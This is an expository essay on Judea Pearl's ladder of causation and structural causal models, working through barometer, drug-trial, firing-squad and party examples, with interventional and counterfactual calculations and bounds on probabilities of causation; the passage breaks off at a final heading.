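# Pearl's ladder of causation and structural causal models as a standard for causal reasoning

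## Why does causation need more than probability?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. First-level questions concern what one observation indicates about another, second-level questions what would happen if somebody intervened, and third-level questions what would have happened had things gone differently. Probability theory handles the first level well but cannot by itself express the other two, so Pearl's framework uses structural causal models (SCMs), which give all three kinds of question an exact meaning. An SCM consists of a set of variables, an equation for each variable the model covers, and probabilities for the outside factors that feed the equations. Epidemiologists and social scientists use SCMs to draw causal conclusions from data, psychologists compare human judgment with them, and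 computer scientists grade language models against them.

### Reading a barometer and setting one

A barometer's reading falls when air pressure drops, and low pressure also brings storms. People can therefore use the reading to forecast the weather, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* traces the example to Jeffrey in 1969. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, the psychologists Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) use it to point out that the same causal knowledge lets someone understand both why the reading predicts storms and why moving the needle has no effect on them.

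Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. The example has three variables, meaning things that can take different values: the pressure (low or high), the reading (low or high) and the storm (yes or no). Over 100 days the pressure is low on 30, and the barometer, a perfect instrument, reads low on exactly those days. Storms follow on 24 of the 30 low-pressure days and on 7 of the other 70. The conditional probability of a storm given a low reading is the share of low-reading days on which a storm follows, 24 out of 30:

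P(storm | reading = low) = 0.8

Now somebody clamps the needle at "low" for another 100 days of the same climate. The pressure goes up and down as before, so storms come on about 31 days. Pearl marks the difference with the word "do":

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.31

Anyone who took the first number for an answer to the second question would expect to bring on 49 extra storms with a clamp.

The record of the first 100 days does not determine which number applies to the clamp. The same record, day for day, could come from a world in which the needle controls the air pressure and the pressure controls the weather. In that world, the clamp would produce storms on 80 days out of 100. People dismiss this possibility because they know how barometers work, but the frequencies do not contain that knowledge. In his lecture *The Eight Pillars of Causal Wisdom*, Pearl (2017) complained that until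 recently his teachers could not have written a formula for the fact that a falling barometer does not cause the coming storm. The do-operator lets us write it as P(storm | do(reading = r)) = P(storm) for every r.

Air pressure is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Confounders in social data are harder to spot. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training programme. People with more schooling or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. Comparing people who enrolled with people who didn't therefore mixes the effect of the training with the effects of schooling and motivation.

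Philosophers tried for decades to define causation in terms of probability. Hans Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes proposed, roughly, that X causes Y if X raises the probability of Y, which their successors wrote as P(Y | X) > P(Y). Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why* (2018), object that by this test ice cream causes crime, since crime is more common in the months when shops sell more ice cream. The obvious solution is to hold background factors constant. Among days when the temperature is 90 degrees, the link between ice cream and crime disappears.

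But the repair works because someone already knew that temperature was the factor to hold fixed. Pearl and Mackenzie report that nobody found a convincing general rule for choosing such factors in purely probabilistic terms. In 1983 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright proposed holding fixed whatever is causally relevant to the effect, but this makes the definition of causation circular. Pearl and Mackenzie conclude that causation should stay undefined, as "point" and "line" do in geometry, while the theory provides a way to answer questions about it.

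This is a good argument against defining causation in terms of probability, but probabilities can still be evidence about causes. Pearl and Mackenzie hold that, given enough causal assumptions, passive observation can sometimes answer a question about an intervention without an experiment.

An experiment is still the most direct way to establish causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a randomised trial of a drug for high blood pressure, in which each patient gets the drug or a placebo depending on a coin flip. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes the drug, but they don't in the trial, so they cannot produce a spurious link between the drug and the result.

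Randomising an experiment, for example with a coin toss, matters more than letting the experimenter choose freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks up the air pressure and then freely sets a barometer dial to match. Storms will still follow low readings, even though the dial doesn't cause them. Setting the dial at random would remove this correlation, but randomising isn't always enough. In a randomised drug trial, patients may recover because they were given a pill, even if the drug is inert. An intervention must also affect the outcome only through the variable it sets.

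A causal graph represents such assumptions with arrows, drawing one from A to B whenever B depends directly on A. The barometer's graph has two arrows, from pressure to reading and from pressure to storm. Leaving out an arrow from reading to storm is also a claim about the world, that the storm does not depend directly on the reading. To represent the clamp, one erases the arrow into the reading and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The coin in the drug trial likewise removes every arrow that normally runs into taking the drug.

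### Three levels of question

Pearl (2018), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, attaches everyday questions to each level. (He also writes "rung" and "layer" for "level".)

An observational query is about P(y | x), the probability that Y = y among cases where X is observed to be x. For example, a doctor may want to know how likely a disease is in patients with a certain symptom, and good records of past patients are enough to answer this.

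"If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?" is an interventional question, written P(y | do(x)). Past records may mislead, because people who took aspirin may have had different headaches from people who did not. A randomised trial would answer the question for the average sufferer.

Whether aspirin cured someone's headache is a counterfactual question. The answer depends on what would have happened without the aspirin, given that the person took it and recovered. Pearl writes such queries as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, when in fact X was x′ and Y was y′. A trial does not answer the question because nobody can go back and withhold the pill from a patient who took it.

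The step from the second level to the third is harder to see, and Wang and colleagues borrow an example to illustrate it. Someone offers a player $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and the player calls heads and loses. Calling heads has the same expected payoff as calling tails, so the interventional effect of choosing one over the other is zero. But given that this player called heads and lost, calling tails would have won $10,000.

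Pearl and Mackenzie describe one of their examples as counterfactual, though by the definitions above it is an interventional query phrased in the past tense. They imagine a million children, of whom 99 percent get a smallpox vaccine. Reactions to the vaccine kill 99 children, while smallpox kills 40 of the unvaccinated, so the raw count seems to favour parents who want vaccination banned. Had nobody been vaccinated, one child in 50 would have caught smallpox and one in five of those would have died, making 4,000 deaths instead of 139. The question is counterfactual in grammar, but the calculation uses no information about what happened to any particular child. A health officer planning next year's campaign would do the same calculation, also assuming that vaccinated children would otherwise have faced the same risk as the unvaccinated. In a footnote, Pearl and Mackenzie give a question that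 does need the third level, which is what would have happened to a particular man who died of smallpox under the other choice.

Pearl's central claim is that the levels are ordered. A model that is enough to answer counterfactual queries is also enough to answer the two lower kinds, but information from a lower level is not, in general, enough to answer queries at a higher one. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) name this ordering after Pearl, whom they credit as the first to study it systematically. They also mention critics, including Tim Maudlin and Philip Dawid, who doubt that one or the other of the upper levels is meaningful.

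### Where the framework came from

Most of the pieces of Pearl's framework are older than his work, and he readily credits some of the people behind them. He dates the subject to the 1920s, when the American biologist Sewall Wright drew "path diagrams" with arrows from causes to effects. In an interview, Pearl calls Wright the first person to express mathematically that X causes Y and not the other way round. Wright used the diagrams to estimate the strength of each causal effect from measured correlations. When critics accused him of deriving causation from correlation, he answered that his conclusions came from correlations combined with causal assumptions, which is still essentially Pearl's position.

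In 1923 Jerzy Neyman, working on controlled experiments, introduced a different notation. Each unit, such as a plot of land or a patient, has a potential outcome for each treatment. Y_1 is the value Y would take under treatment 1, and Y_0 is the value it would take under treatment 0. Donald Rubin extended the idea to non-experimental studies in 1974. We can observe only one of a unit's potential outcomes, so, as Wang and colleagues put it, causal inference becomes a problem of missing data. Neyman's notation also makes Pearl's complaint about his teachers seem exaggerated. A statistician in 1923 could have written that the dial does not cause storms by giving each day the same potential outcome under a low and a high reading, though few wrote such things, and that may be closer to what Pearl meant.

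Economists supplied the idea of replacing equations. By Pearl's account, economists before Trygve Haavelmo used equations that clearly meant more than ordinary algebra, but they could not state what the extra meaning was. Haavelmo proposed in 1943 that an economist who writes such an equation has in mind an experiment that sets the quantities on the right-hand side, with the equation giving the response on the left. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold modeled a government that fixes a price. They "wiped out" the equation that normally determines the price and kept the others. This is essentially the do-operator, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* record that Pearl readily acknowledges the debt to econometrics. In the early 1990s Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines carried out the same operation on graphs by removing arrows.

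Credit is a sensitive matter in this field, and the people who write its history took part in it. Wang and two co-authors, one of whom is James Robins, point out that Robins had a notation for interventions in 1986, along with the basic formula for computing their effects, which Spirtes's group and Pearl later rediscovered. Pearl also dates Robins's formula to 1986, so the two accounts agree on that point.

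Pearl joined the graphs, the equations and the counterfactuals in one system with rules for calculating. He presented it to statisticians mainly in a 1995 *Biometrika* paper, and recalls that Dawid, the editor, overruled every negative reviewer to print it. His book *Causality* followed in 2000, and its first chapter already contains the three levels, according to a short note called *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*. The name came later. Pearl spoke of a "ladder of causation" in the 2017 lecture, and *The Book of Why*, which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie for general readers, spread the phrase the following year.

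### Pearl's change of mind, and two claims to keep apart

Pearl originally thought probability was enough to account for causation. In the 1980s he developed Bayesian networks, graphs that let a computer update many connected probabilities at once. His 1988 book on them, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, treated causal language as a convenient shorthand for patterns of relevance among variables. Pearl, writing with Mackenzie, later confessed to having held this view. The arrows in those networks nearly always ran from causes to effects, and practitioners found that diagnostic systems became unmanageable with the arrows reversed, but Pearl and his colleagues mostly attributed this to habit.

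By 2000, Pearl had reversed his view and considered causation more basic than probability. In *Preface to the First Edition* (posted online in 2013 but first published in *Causality* in 2000), Pearl (2013) calls causal relationships the "fundamental building blocks both of physical reality and of human understanding" and treats probabilities as surface phenomena that the causal machinery produces.

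That sentence claims much more than the barometer example supports. The example shows that a table of frequencies leaves questions about interventions open, but it doesn't show that reality consists of causal relationships, or anything about how people think. Pearl and Mackenzie acknowledge part of this. Pearl says he can prove mathematically that the three levels differ in which questions they can answer, but he cannot prove his story about human evolution, in which the ability to imagine what did not happen set off the rapid advance of our species. He also believes, without claiming proof, that human brains use something like a causal graph.

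The normative claim about the ladder is that good causal reasoning respects its levels. Such reasoning does not answer a question about doing with evidence that bears only on seeing, and when it moves up a level, it relies on assumptions that somebody could state. The descriptive claim is that people in fact think this way. Waldmann and Hagmayer note that researchers first developed causal networks as accounts of how one ought to infer causes, in a form that machines could run, and that psychologists only later proposed them as theories of human learning and reasoning. Bareinboim and colleagues move from the formal to the descriptive in a single sentence, remarking that the concepts of each level have a formal language and also correspond to distinct notions in human cognition. The first part of that remark is a matter of mathematics, but the part about cognition has to be tested by experiment.

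Either claim could be true without the other. Experiments showing that people confuse seeing with doing would not refute the norm, just as people's mistakes in arithmetic do not refute arithmetic. A critic of the norm has to find sound causal reasoning that violates it, or argue that some of its questions have no definite meaning.

The separation is not perfectly clean, though, because intuition is also evidence for the norm. Pearl and Mackenzie describe a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot only on a captain's signal. If we see one soldier fire, the other must have fired too. If the first soldier instead decides to fire without a signal, the prisoner still dies, but the second soldier presumably did not fire. The model gives this answer once we erase the arrow from the captain to the first soldier, and Pearl and Mackenzie treat its agreement with what people would say anyway as a point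 in the model's favour. If such agreement supports the rule, then steady disagreement, in cases people have thought through, ought to be some evidence against it.

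## What is a structural causal model, and how does it answer the three kinds of question?

Erasing one arrow was enough in the firing-squad example because everyone in it always obeys orders. Most causal questions concern cases that differ from one another, such as patients who respond differently to the same drug. To answer them, a model also has to specify how each variable depends on its causes and how common each sort of case is. An SCM adds this information to the graph.

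### The four parts of a model

Bareinboim and colleagues define an SCM as a list of four things, M = ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

- U is the set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model.
- V is the set of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines.
- F is a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable, which compute its value from some of the other variables in U and V.
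- P(U) is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

Their main example is an invented drug for an unnamed disease. The endogenous variables are hypertension (Z), taking the drug (X) and survival (Y), each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are four exogenous variables, also equal to 1 or 0. U_r is a natural resistance to the disease, which 25 percent of patients have. U_z, U_x and U_y stand for unexplained influences on hypertension, treatment and survival, and they equal 1 with probability 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7. All four are independent of each other. The equations are:

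Z = 1 if U_r = 1 and U_z = 1; otherwise Z = 0

X = 1 if Z = 1 and U_x = 1, or if Z = 0 and U_x = 0; otherwise X = 0

Y = 1 if X = 1 and U_r = 1, or if X = 0 and U_y = U_r; otherwise Y = 0

In this model, only resistant patients get hypertension, and 95 percent of them do. Doctors prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension and withhold it from the rest, but do the reverse in one case out of ten. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. U_y is included to make outcomes vary. It has no natural interpretation, because the value at which an untreated resistant patient survives is the one at which an untreated patient without resistance dies.

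A unit is one setting of all the exogenous variables, so this model has sixteen units. One of them is a patient with U_r = 1, U_z = 1, U_x = 1 and U_y = 0. Under the equations, this patient has hypertension, gets the drug and survives. This unit has probability 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.064.

The equations can be solved from top to bottom because none uses a variable that a later equation determines. Bareinboim and colleagues assume that every model's equations can be ordered this way, which makes the model acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Each unit then has exactly one value for every variable. A model of a market in which price and demand each depend on the other violates this assumption, and its equations may have several solutions or none.

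The equations also differ from ordinary algebra in having a direction. Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, takes a disease of severity x that produces a symptom of severity y, with u_Y standing for everything else that affects the symptom:

y = βx + u_Y

An equation in an SCM is like an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side sets the left-hand side and never the reverse. Algebra lets us rewrite this one as x = (y − u_Y)/β, but that form makes it look as if the symptom produced the disease.

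Pearl also requires the equations to be autonomous, meaning that each would stay the same if somebody changed one of the others. In the drug model, doctors could adopt a new prescribing rule without altering how bodies respond to the drug. Everything the model implies about interventions depends on this assumption, which can fail. If some patients survive partly because they trust a doctor who chose the drug for them, changing how doctors choose also changes the equation for survival.

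### Who survives under the doctors' rule

To find the probability of an event at the observational level, we solve the original equations for every unit and add up the probabilities of the units in which the event happens. With Y(u) for the value of Y in unit u, the rule is:

P(Y = y) = the sum of P(u) over all units u with Y(u) = y

A conditional probability is a ratio of two such sums. The units in which the patient takes the drug have a total probability of 0.29, and those in which the patient takes it and survives have 0.215. The survival rate among patients who take the drug is therefore

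P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.215 / 0.29 = 0.741

Among patients who don't take it, the same calculation gives 0.227 / 0.71 = 0.320. The drug appears to more than double a patient's chances.

It helps to turn the probabilities into a population of 10,000 patients:

| | Took the drug | Took it and survived | Went without | Went without and survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 2,150 | 2,150 | 350 | 245 |
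| Not resistant | 750 | 0 | 6,750 | 2,025 |
| All patients | 2,900 | 2,150 | 7,100 | 2,270 |

Nobody in the story can measure resistance, so an analyst comparing patients who took the drug with those who didn't sees only the bottom row.

### Giving the drug to everyone

Suppose a health official now orders that every patient take the drug. The do-operator represents this order by deleting the equation for X and putting X = 1 in its place. The other equations stay as they were, and so does P(U), because the order doesn't change what sort of people the patients are. Bareinboim and colleagues call the altered model a submodel, M_x. Solving it for a unit u gives that unit's potential outcome, Y_x(u). The interventional rule is the observational one with the altered equations:

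P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = the sum of P(u) over all units u with Y_x(u) = y

With X fixed at 1, the equation for survival reduces to "Y = 1 if U_r = 1", so only resistant patients live:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25

If the official bans the drug instead, 70 percent of resistant patients and 30 percent of the others live:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40

So the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points on average, even though the survival rate under the doctors' rule is 42 points higher among patients who take it than among those who don't.

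The reversal occurs because doctors prescribe the drug for hypertension, which only resistant patients have. As a result, 74 percent of the patients who take the drug are resistant, compared with 5 percent of those who don't. The survival rate among patients who take the drug is high mostly because so many of them are resistant, and 70 percent of resistant patients would have lived anyway. Under the official's order, treatment no longer depends on hypertension, and all 7,500 patients without resistance get the drug and die.

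Pearl interprets a structural equation as a claim about what would happen if a variable were changed. In his example, β is the amount by which the symptom would change if the disease became one unit more severe, whether or not some confounder also links the two in the data. He is answering Paul Holland, a proponent of the potential-outcome approach, who wrote in 1995 that he could only make sense of an equation like y = a + bx + ε as shorthand for how y is distributed among cases with a given x. Pearl says a structural equation has nothing to do with that distribution. The drug model shows the difference. Its equation for survival, together with the 25 percent who are resistant, gives a survival rate of 0.25 when X is set to 1. The rate among patients observed to have X = 1 is 0.741, which can't be calculated from the survival equation without knowing how doctors prescribe.

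The 15-point drop does not justify banning the drug, because 4,420 of the 10,000 patients survive under the doctors' rule and only 4,000 would survive under a ban. The drop is an average over two groups that respond very differently to the drug, and an interventional query can consider patients with and without hypertension separately. Among patients with hypertension, everyone survives if given the drug and 70 percent survive without it. Among the rest, 2 percent survive with the drug and 31 percent without it. The best of these policies is for doctors to follow their rule without exceptions, which means replacing the equation for X with X = Z instead of a constant. About 47 percent of patients would then survive.

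A randomised trial that recorded blood pressure would reveal the two groups. All the numbers here come from the equations. Estimating them from hospital records without a trial requires further assumptions.

Bareinboim and colleagues also give a simpler example, in which nothing is hidden except two dice. Somebody rolls them and reports only their sum, X = U_1 + U_2, and their difference, Y = U_1 − U_2. The difference is zero whenever the dice match, which has a probability of 1/6. If we learn that the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so the difference is certainly zero:

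P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1

Now suppose the person misreports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. This replaces the equation for X with X = 2 and leaves the dice alone, so

P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6

As with the barometer, the sum is informative about the difference only because both depend on the same outside factors.

### What would have happened to the patients who died

Of the 10,000 patients, 4,830 went without the drug and died. Their families might ask whether the drug would have saved them. Bareinboim and colleagues write this counterfactual query as P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), where Y_1 is the outcome with the drug. The query involves both the original equations and the version with X = 1.

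The counterfactual rule can use any number of versions of the model at once. We solve each version for every unit, keep the units that fit every part of the description, and add up their probabilities. For the families' question, we find the total probability of the units that die untreated in the original model but survive in the altered one, then divide it by the total probability of all units that die untreated in the original model.

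Pearl's three-step procedure arrives at the same answer in a more intuitive order. The steps are usually called abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means using the evidence to update our beliefs about which unit we are dealing with. Only four of the sixteen units go without the drug and die. Together they have a probability of 0.483, and dividing each one's probability by this total gives its updated probability:

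| Resistant | U_z | U_x | U_y | Original probability | Updated probability | Outcome with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0236 | 0.049 | Dies |
| No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4489 | 0.929 | Dies |
| Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.007 | Survives |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0071 | 0.015 | Survives |

The action step replaces the equation for X with X = 1, just as the official's order did. The prediction step solves the altered equations again using the updated probabilities, which gives the outcomes in the last column. Only the two resistant units survive, so

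P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0) = 0.0105 / 0.483 = 0.022

The drug would have saved about 2 percent of these patients. The model gives 25 percent for the population as a whole, and the difference is due entirely to abduction. Not taking the drug and dying are both signs that a patient had no resistance, and patients without resistance die if they take the drug.

The same steps apply to the 2,270 patients who went without the drug and lived. Of these, 245 were resistant, so about 11 percent would have survived with the drug and the other 89 percent would have died.

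Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors knew what they were doing. That is fair on balance, but it overlooks the patients who died because they took the drug. Their two calculations cover only patients who went without it, but we can also use the model to check those who took it. Of the 2,150 who took it and survived, 30 percent, or 645, would have died without it. But 750 patients without resistance also took it and died, and 225 of them would otherwise have lived. Compared with a ban, the doctors' prescribing therefore saves 645 patients and kills 225, and the net gain of 420 matches the difference between 4,420 and 4,000 survivors.

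### Why the updating step matters

Sometimes the evidence identifies the unit completely, and then the answer contains no probabilities. In Pearl's equation for the symptom, suppose β is 2 and a patient has a disease of severity 3 and a symptom of severity 7. The other influences on the symptom must add up to u_Y = 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. If the disease's severity had been 5, the symptom's would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The imagined case keeps the actual value of u_Y, which is the part of this patient's symptom that the disease doesn't explain.

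*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) uses a fire to show what goes wrong without abduction. A fire starts if somebody strikes a match and there is oxygen in the room. In an artificial version, two fair coins independently determine whether there is oxygen and whether somebody strikes the match. If we intervene to strike the match, the probability of fire is 1/2, the chance that there is oxygen. But if we already know that nothing is burning, we can rule out the case with both oxygen and a struck match. That leaves three equally likely cases, only one of which has oxygen, so the probability that striking the match would have started a fire is 1/3.

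Pearl presents 1/3 as the match's "probability of sufficiency", but his definition gives 1/2. He defines this quantity as the probability that X = 1 would have produced Y = 1, given that in fact X = 0 and Y = 0. The evidence therefore includes that nobody struck the match, which leaves two cases, one with oxygen and one without, so the answer is the same as for the intervention. The figure of 1/3 is correct for someone who knows only that there is no fire. This shows that a counterfactual probability depends on exactly what evidence is used in the first step.

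Pearl's other version of the story avoids the problem. A single coin now decides both things, so that either there is oxygen and somebody strikes the match, or there is no oxygen and nobody does. Striking the match from outside still starts a fire half the time. But if there is no fire, there is no oxygen either, and a match could not have started one. The interventional answer is 1/2 and the counterfactual answer is 0, with or without the extra evidence about the match. (The 2 percent in the drug example is also a probability of sufficiency, that of the drug for survival.)

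### Probabilities across two worlds

Some statisticians have doubted that counterfactuals can have joint probabilities. For example, nobody can observe both that a patient would survive with a drug and that the same patient would die without it. Philip Dawid objected in 2000 to treating such pairs of outcomes as having a joint distribution. Pearl answers that the model's equations, altered once to give the drug and once to withhold it, determine whether each claim is true of a given unit. The probability that both claims are true is therefore the sum of the probabilities of the units for which both hold.

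In the drug model, resistant patients with U_y = 0 would survive only with the drug, and they make up 7.5 percent of the population. Non-resistant patients with U_y = 0 would survive only without it, and they make up 22.5 percent. The drug therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points on average. This answers the charge that the joint statement is meaningless, at least for someone who accepts the model, but it doesn't provide a way to check the two percentages.

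A fully specified model determines the answer to every such question. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim give a small example in which a diet affects two health measures, such as body-mass index and cholesterol. The model has eight units, and a table lists 24 potential outcomes for each. Answering a query at any of the three levels then only requires picking out the units that fit and adding up their probabilities. But Yang and Bareinboim point out that people rarely know a real system's SCM in this much detail.

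A causal Bayesian network replaces each equation with a table of probabilities, which is enough to work out the effect of an intervention but not to answer a counterfactual question about a particular patient. The table for survival might record that patients without resistance who go untreated survive with probability 0.3, but the network has no U_y to determine which of these patients survive. It therefore has no value to carry over from a patient's actual case to the imagined one, as u_Y was in the symptom example.

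According to *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024), Pearl's book *Causality* gives the three-step procedure correctly for models with equations but later asserts that it also works for causal Bayesian networks, a claim Beckers showed to be incorrect in 2023. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl writes that such networks are enough to determine the effects of all possible actions, but not what would have happened had we acted differently. Determining the latter requires both the equations and the distribution of the exogenous variables.

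## What do the exogenous variables do?

An SCM depends on its exogenous variables in four ways, so they are more than placeholders for whatever the modeller couldn't explain. A complete assignment of values to them identifies one unit, such as a particular patient. Their distribution supplies all the randomness in the model, because the equations are deterministic. An exogenous variable that appears in two equations acts as a hidden confounder. The exogenous variables also keep their values when we move from what happened to what would have happened, so the counterfactual is about the same patient.

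In the drug model, natural resistance plays all of these roles. It varies randomly among patients, affects both hypertension and survival, and stays the same when we imagine a patient receiving a different treatment.

### When two equations share an exogenous variable

Bareinboim and colleagues call a model Markovian if the exogenous variables in one equation are independent of those in any other. Their wider class of semi-Markovian models lets equations share exogenous variables and lets those variables depend on each other. The drug model has four independent exogenous variables, but it is only semi-Markovian because two of its equations share one of them, resistance.

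The same system can have a model of either sort, depending on which variables the modeller includes. If air pressure is an endogenous variable, the reading and the storm share no exogenous variable, and the barometer model is Markovian. If the modeller leaves pressure out, it becomes an exogenous variable that appears in both equations.

Pearl holds that adding the hidden common causes to the graph always removes the problem. Beckers (2025) disagrees in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, using the example of a cue ball that strikes two others, each lined up with a different pocket. Suppose the model represents the common cause only by whether the balls collided. Given a collision, learning that the left ball went in still changes the probability that the right one did, so including the common cause hasn't explained the correlation. Recording the cue ball's exact momentum would explain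 it, and defenders of Pearl's view advise choosing variables at that level of detail. Beckers replies that this advice is useless until someone says, without begging the question, how much detail is enough.

### Four response types

An exogenous variable can stand for any number of outside factors, but when the cause and the effect each have two values, those factors can make the effect respond to the cause in only four ways. Balke and Pearl illustrate this in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013, first published in 1994) with the example of Bob, who goes to 90 percent of the parties Ann attends and 10 percent of those she misses. The exceptions might be due to illness, a deadline or a quarrel. Whatever the reason, on a given night Bob would go whether or not Ann does, go only if she does, go only if she doesn't, or stay at home either way.

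These are the four response types. For a treatment and a recovery, they amount to recovering always, being helped, being harmed, and recovering never. We can sort every setting of the exogenous variables into one of the four groups and lose nothing that affects the outcome. In the drug model, the four combinations of U_r and U_y match the types one for one:

| Response type | With the drug | Without it | Share of patients |
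|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Survives | Survives | 17.5% |
| Helped | Survives | Dies | 7.5% |
| Harmed | Dies | Survives | 22.5% |
| Never | Dies | Dies | 52.5% |

The number of response types grows quickly with the number of causes. A binary outcome has 16 response types if it has two binary causes and 256 if it has three.

Suppose neither Ann nor Bob came to the party. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If his only reason for missing her parties is that he is sometimes angry and does the opposite of what she does, he certainly would have, because an angry Bob would have come without her. If his only reason is illness, Balke and Pearl put the probability at 90 percent. But in their equations Bob follows Ann on 80 percent of nights, stays at home regardless on 10 percent and goes regardless on 10 percent, so the probability is 80/90, or about 89 percent. We cannot tell from Bob's attendance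 record which explanation is right.

To calculate such answers, Balke and Pearl draw the graph twice, once for the actual party and once for the imagined one, and connect both copies to the same response types. Bob's type that night stays the same while Ann's attendance changes. (Some psychological models of how people imagine alternatives redraw part of the background instead.)

### How many patients did the treatment help?

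Consider a large randomised trial in which 60 percent of treated patients recover and 40 percent of untreated patients do. Randomising gives both groups the same mix of response types, apart from sampling error, so

always + helped = 60%

always + harmed = 40%

Subtracting one from the other shows that the helped outnumber the harmed by 20 percentage points. The four shares must also add up to 100 percent, which still leaves one of them free. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, use these recovery rates for two imaginary subgroups, one with nobody harmed and one with 30 percent harmed. The table adds two further possibilities:

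| | Always | Helped | Harmed | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody harmed | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Independent potential outcomes | 24% | 36% | 16% | 24% |
| Wu and Wang's second subgroup | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| As many harmed as possible | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The trial would give the same results in every row, however many patients it enrolled. The share of patients helped can therefore be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent.

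Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation* (first published in 2000), call this share the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS. Let p₁ be the recovery rate if everyone is treated and p₀ the rate if nobody is. A trial alone then gives

max[0, p₁ − p₀] ≤ PNS ≤ min[p₁, 1 − p₀]

The lower bound holds because any extra recoveries under treatment must come from people the treatment helps. The upper bound holds because everyone the treatment helps belongs to both the group who would recover with it and the group who would not recover without it, so the people helped cannot outnumber either group. Tian and Pearl show that no tighter bounds are possible without more data or stronger assumptions.

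A related quantity, the probability of necessity, is the probability that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. Tian and Pearl prove that, without confounding, it is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the disease rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2, which guarantees that the exposure was more likely than not to have been necessary. That may also be true at a lower relative risk. If 60 percent of exposed people and 40 percent of unexposed people fell ill, the relative risk would be 1.5, and the probability of necessity could be anything from one third to 1.

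Records of what people chose for themselves can narrow the bounds on PNS, even when the choices are confounded. Let p be the recovery rate under the usual choices. Let b be the share of people who either took the treatment and did not recover or went without it and did. Tian and Pearl's combined bounds are

max[0, p₁ − p₀, p − p₀, p₁ − p] ≤ PNS ≤ min[p₁, 1 − p₀, 1 − b, p₁ − p₀ + b]

In the drug model, with survival in place of recovery, a trial alone would put the share of patients helped by the drug between 0 and 25 percent. Adding hospital records from the doctors' rule narrows the range to between 4.2 and 15.2 percent. The lower bound is the difference between the 44.2 percent who survive under that rule and the 40 percent who would survive if the drug were banned, since only patients helped by the drug can raise survival above the latter figure. The upper bound depends on how many patients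 the drug could harm. Anyone harmed by it either took it and died or went without it and lived, and those two groups make up 30.2 percent of patients. The share harmed exceeds the share helped by 15 points, so at most 15.2 percent can be helped. The true share in the model is 7.5 percent.

### What would narrow the range further?

If the treatment harms nobody, an assumption known as monotonicity, the share helped in the 60/40 trial is exactly 20 percent. Data can sometimes refute this assumption. A trial of the drug in the drug model would, because fewer patients survive with the drug than without it. But the 60/40 trial is consistent with both no harm and a great deal of harm, so the assumption has to come from knowledge of how the treatment works.

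A weaker assumption concerns the correlation, ρ, between recovering if treated and recovering if untreated. For this trial, the relation is

share helped = 0.36 − 0.24ρ

Wu and Wang report a 2026 argument by Wu and other colleagues that it is often reasonable to assume a positive correlation, since sturdy patients, for example, tend to do well with or without treatment. Ruling out negative correlations is a modest assumption, but it narrows the range considerably, from 20–60 percent to 20–36 percent. The assumption could still be wrong, for example if two diseases look alike and the treatment cures one and aggravates the other. Many patients will then recover under only one of the two options, and the correlation may be negative.

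Outcomes such as blood pressure are harder because they have many possible values, so one correlation no longer determines the joint distribution of the potential outcomes. Statisticians often use a copula, a formula that combines two distributions into a joint one. Others assume that each person would keep the same rank in the population under either treatment. Wu and Wang also describe recent work that combines several experiments to identify the joint distribution of categorical outcomes. They warn that the conditions for all these methods may be too restrictive in practice, so many researchers settle for bounds.

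Knowing more about the causal graph can tighten Tian and Pearl's bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete causal knowledge to exclude some of the joint distributions those bounds allow. Even wide bounds can be useful, as Maringgele illustrates in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), a bachelor's thesis that compares bounding methods on thousands of simulated datasets. An educational programme might have an average effect of about zero while the bounds show that it helped between 12 and 23 percent of pupils, which means it must have harmed about as many others. A school could then try to find the pupils it helps instead of scrapping the programme.

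### Ignorance or chance?

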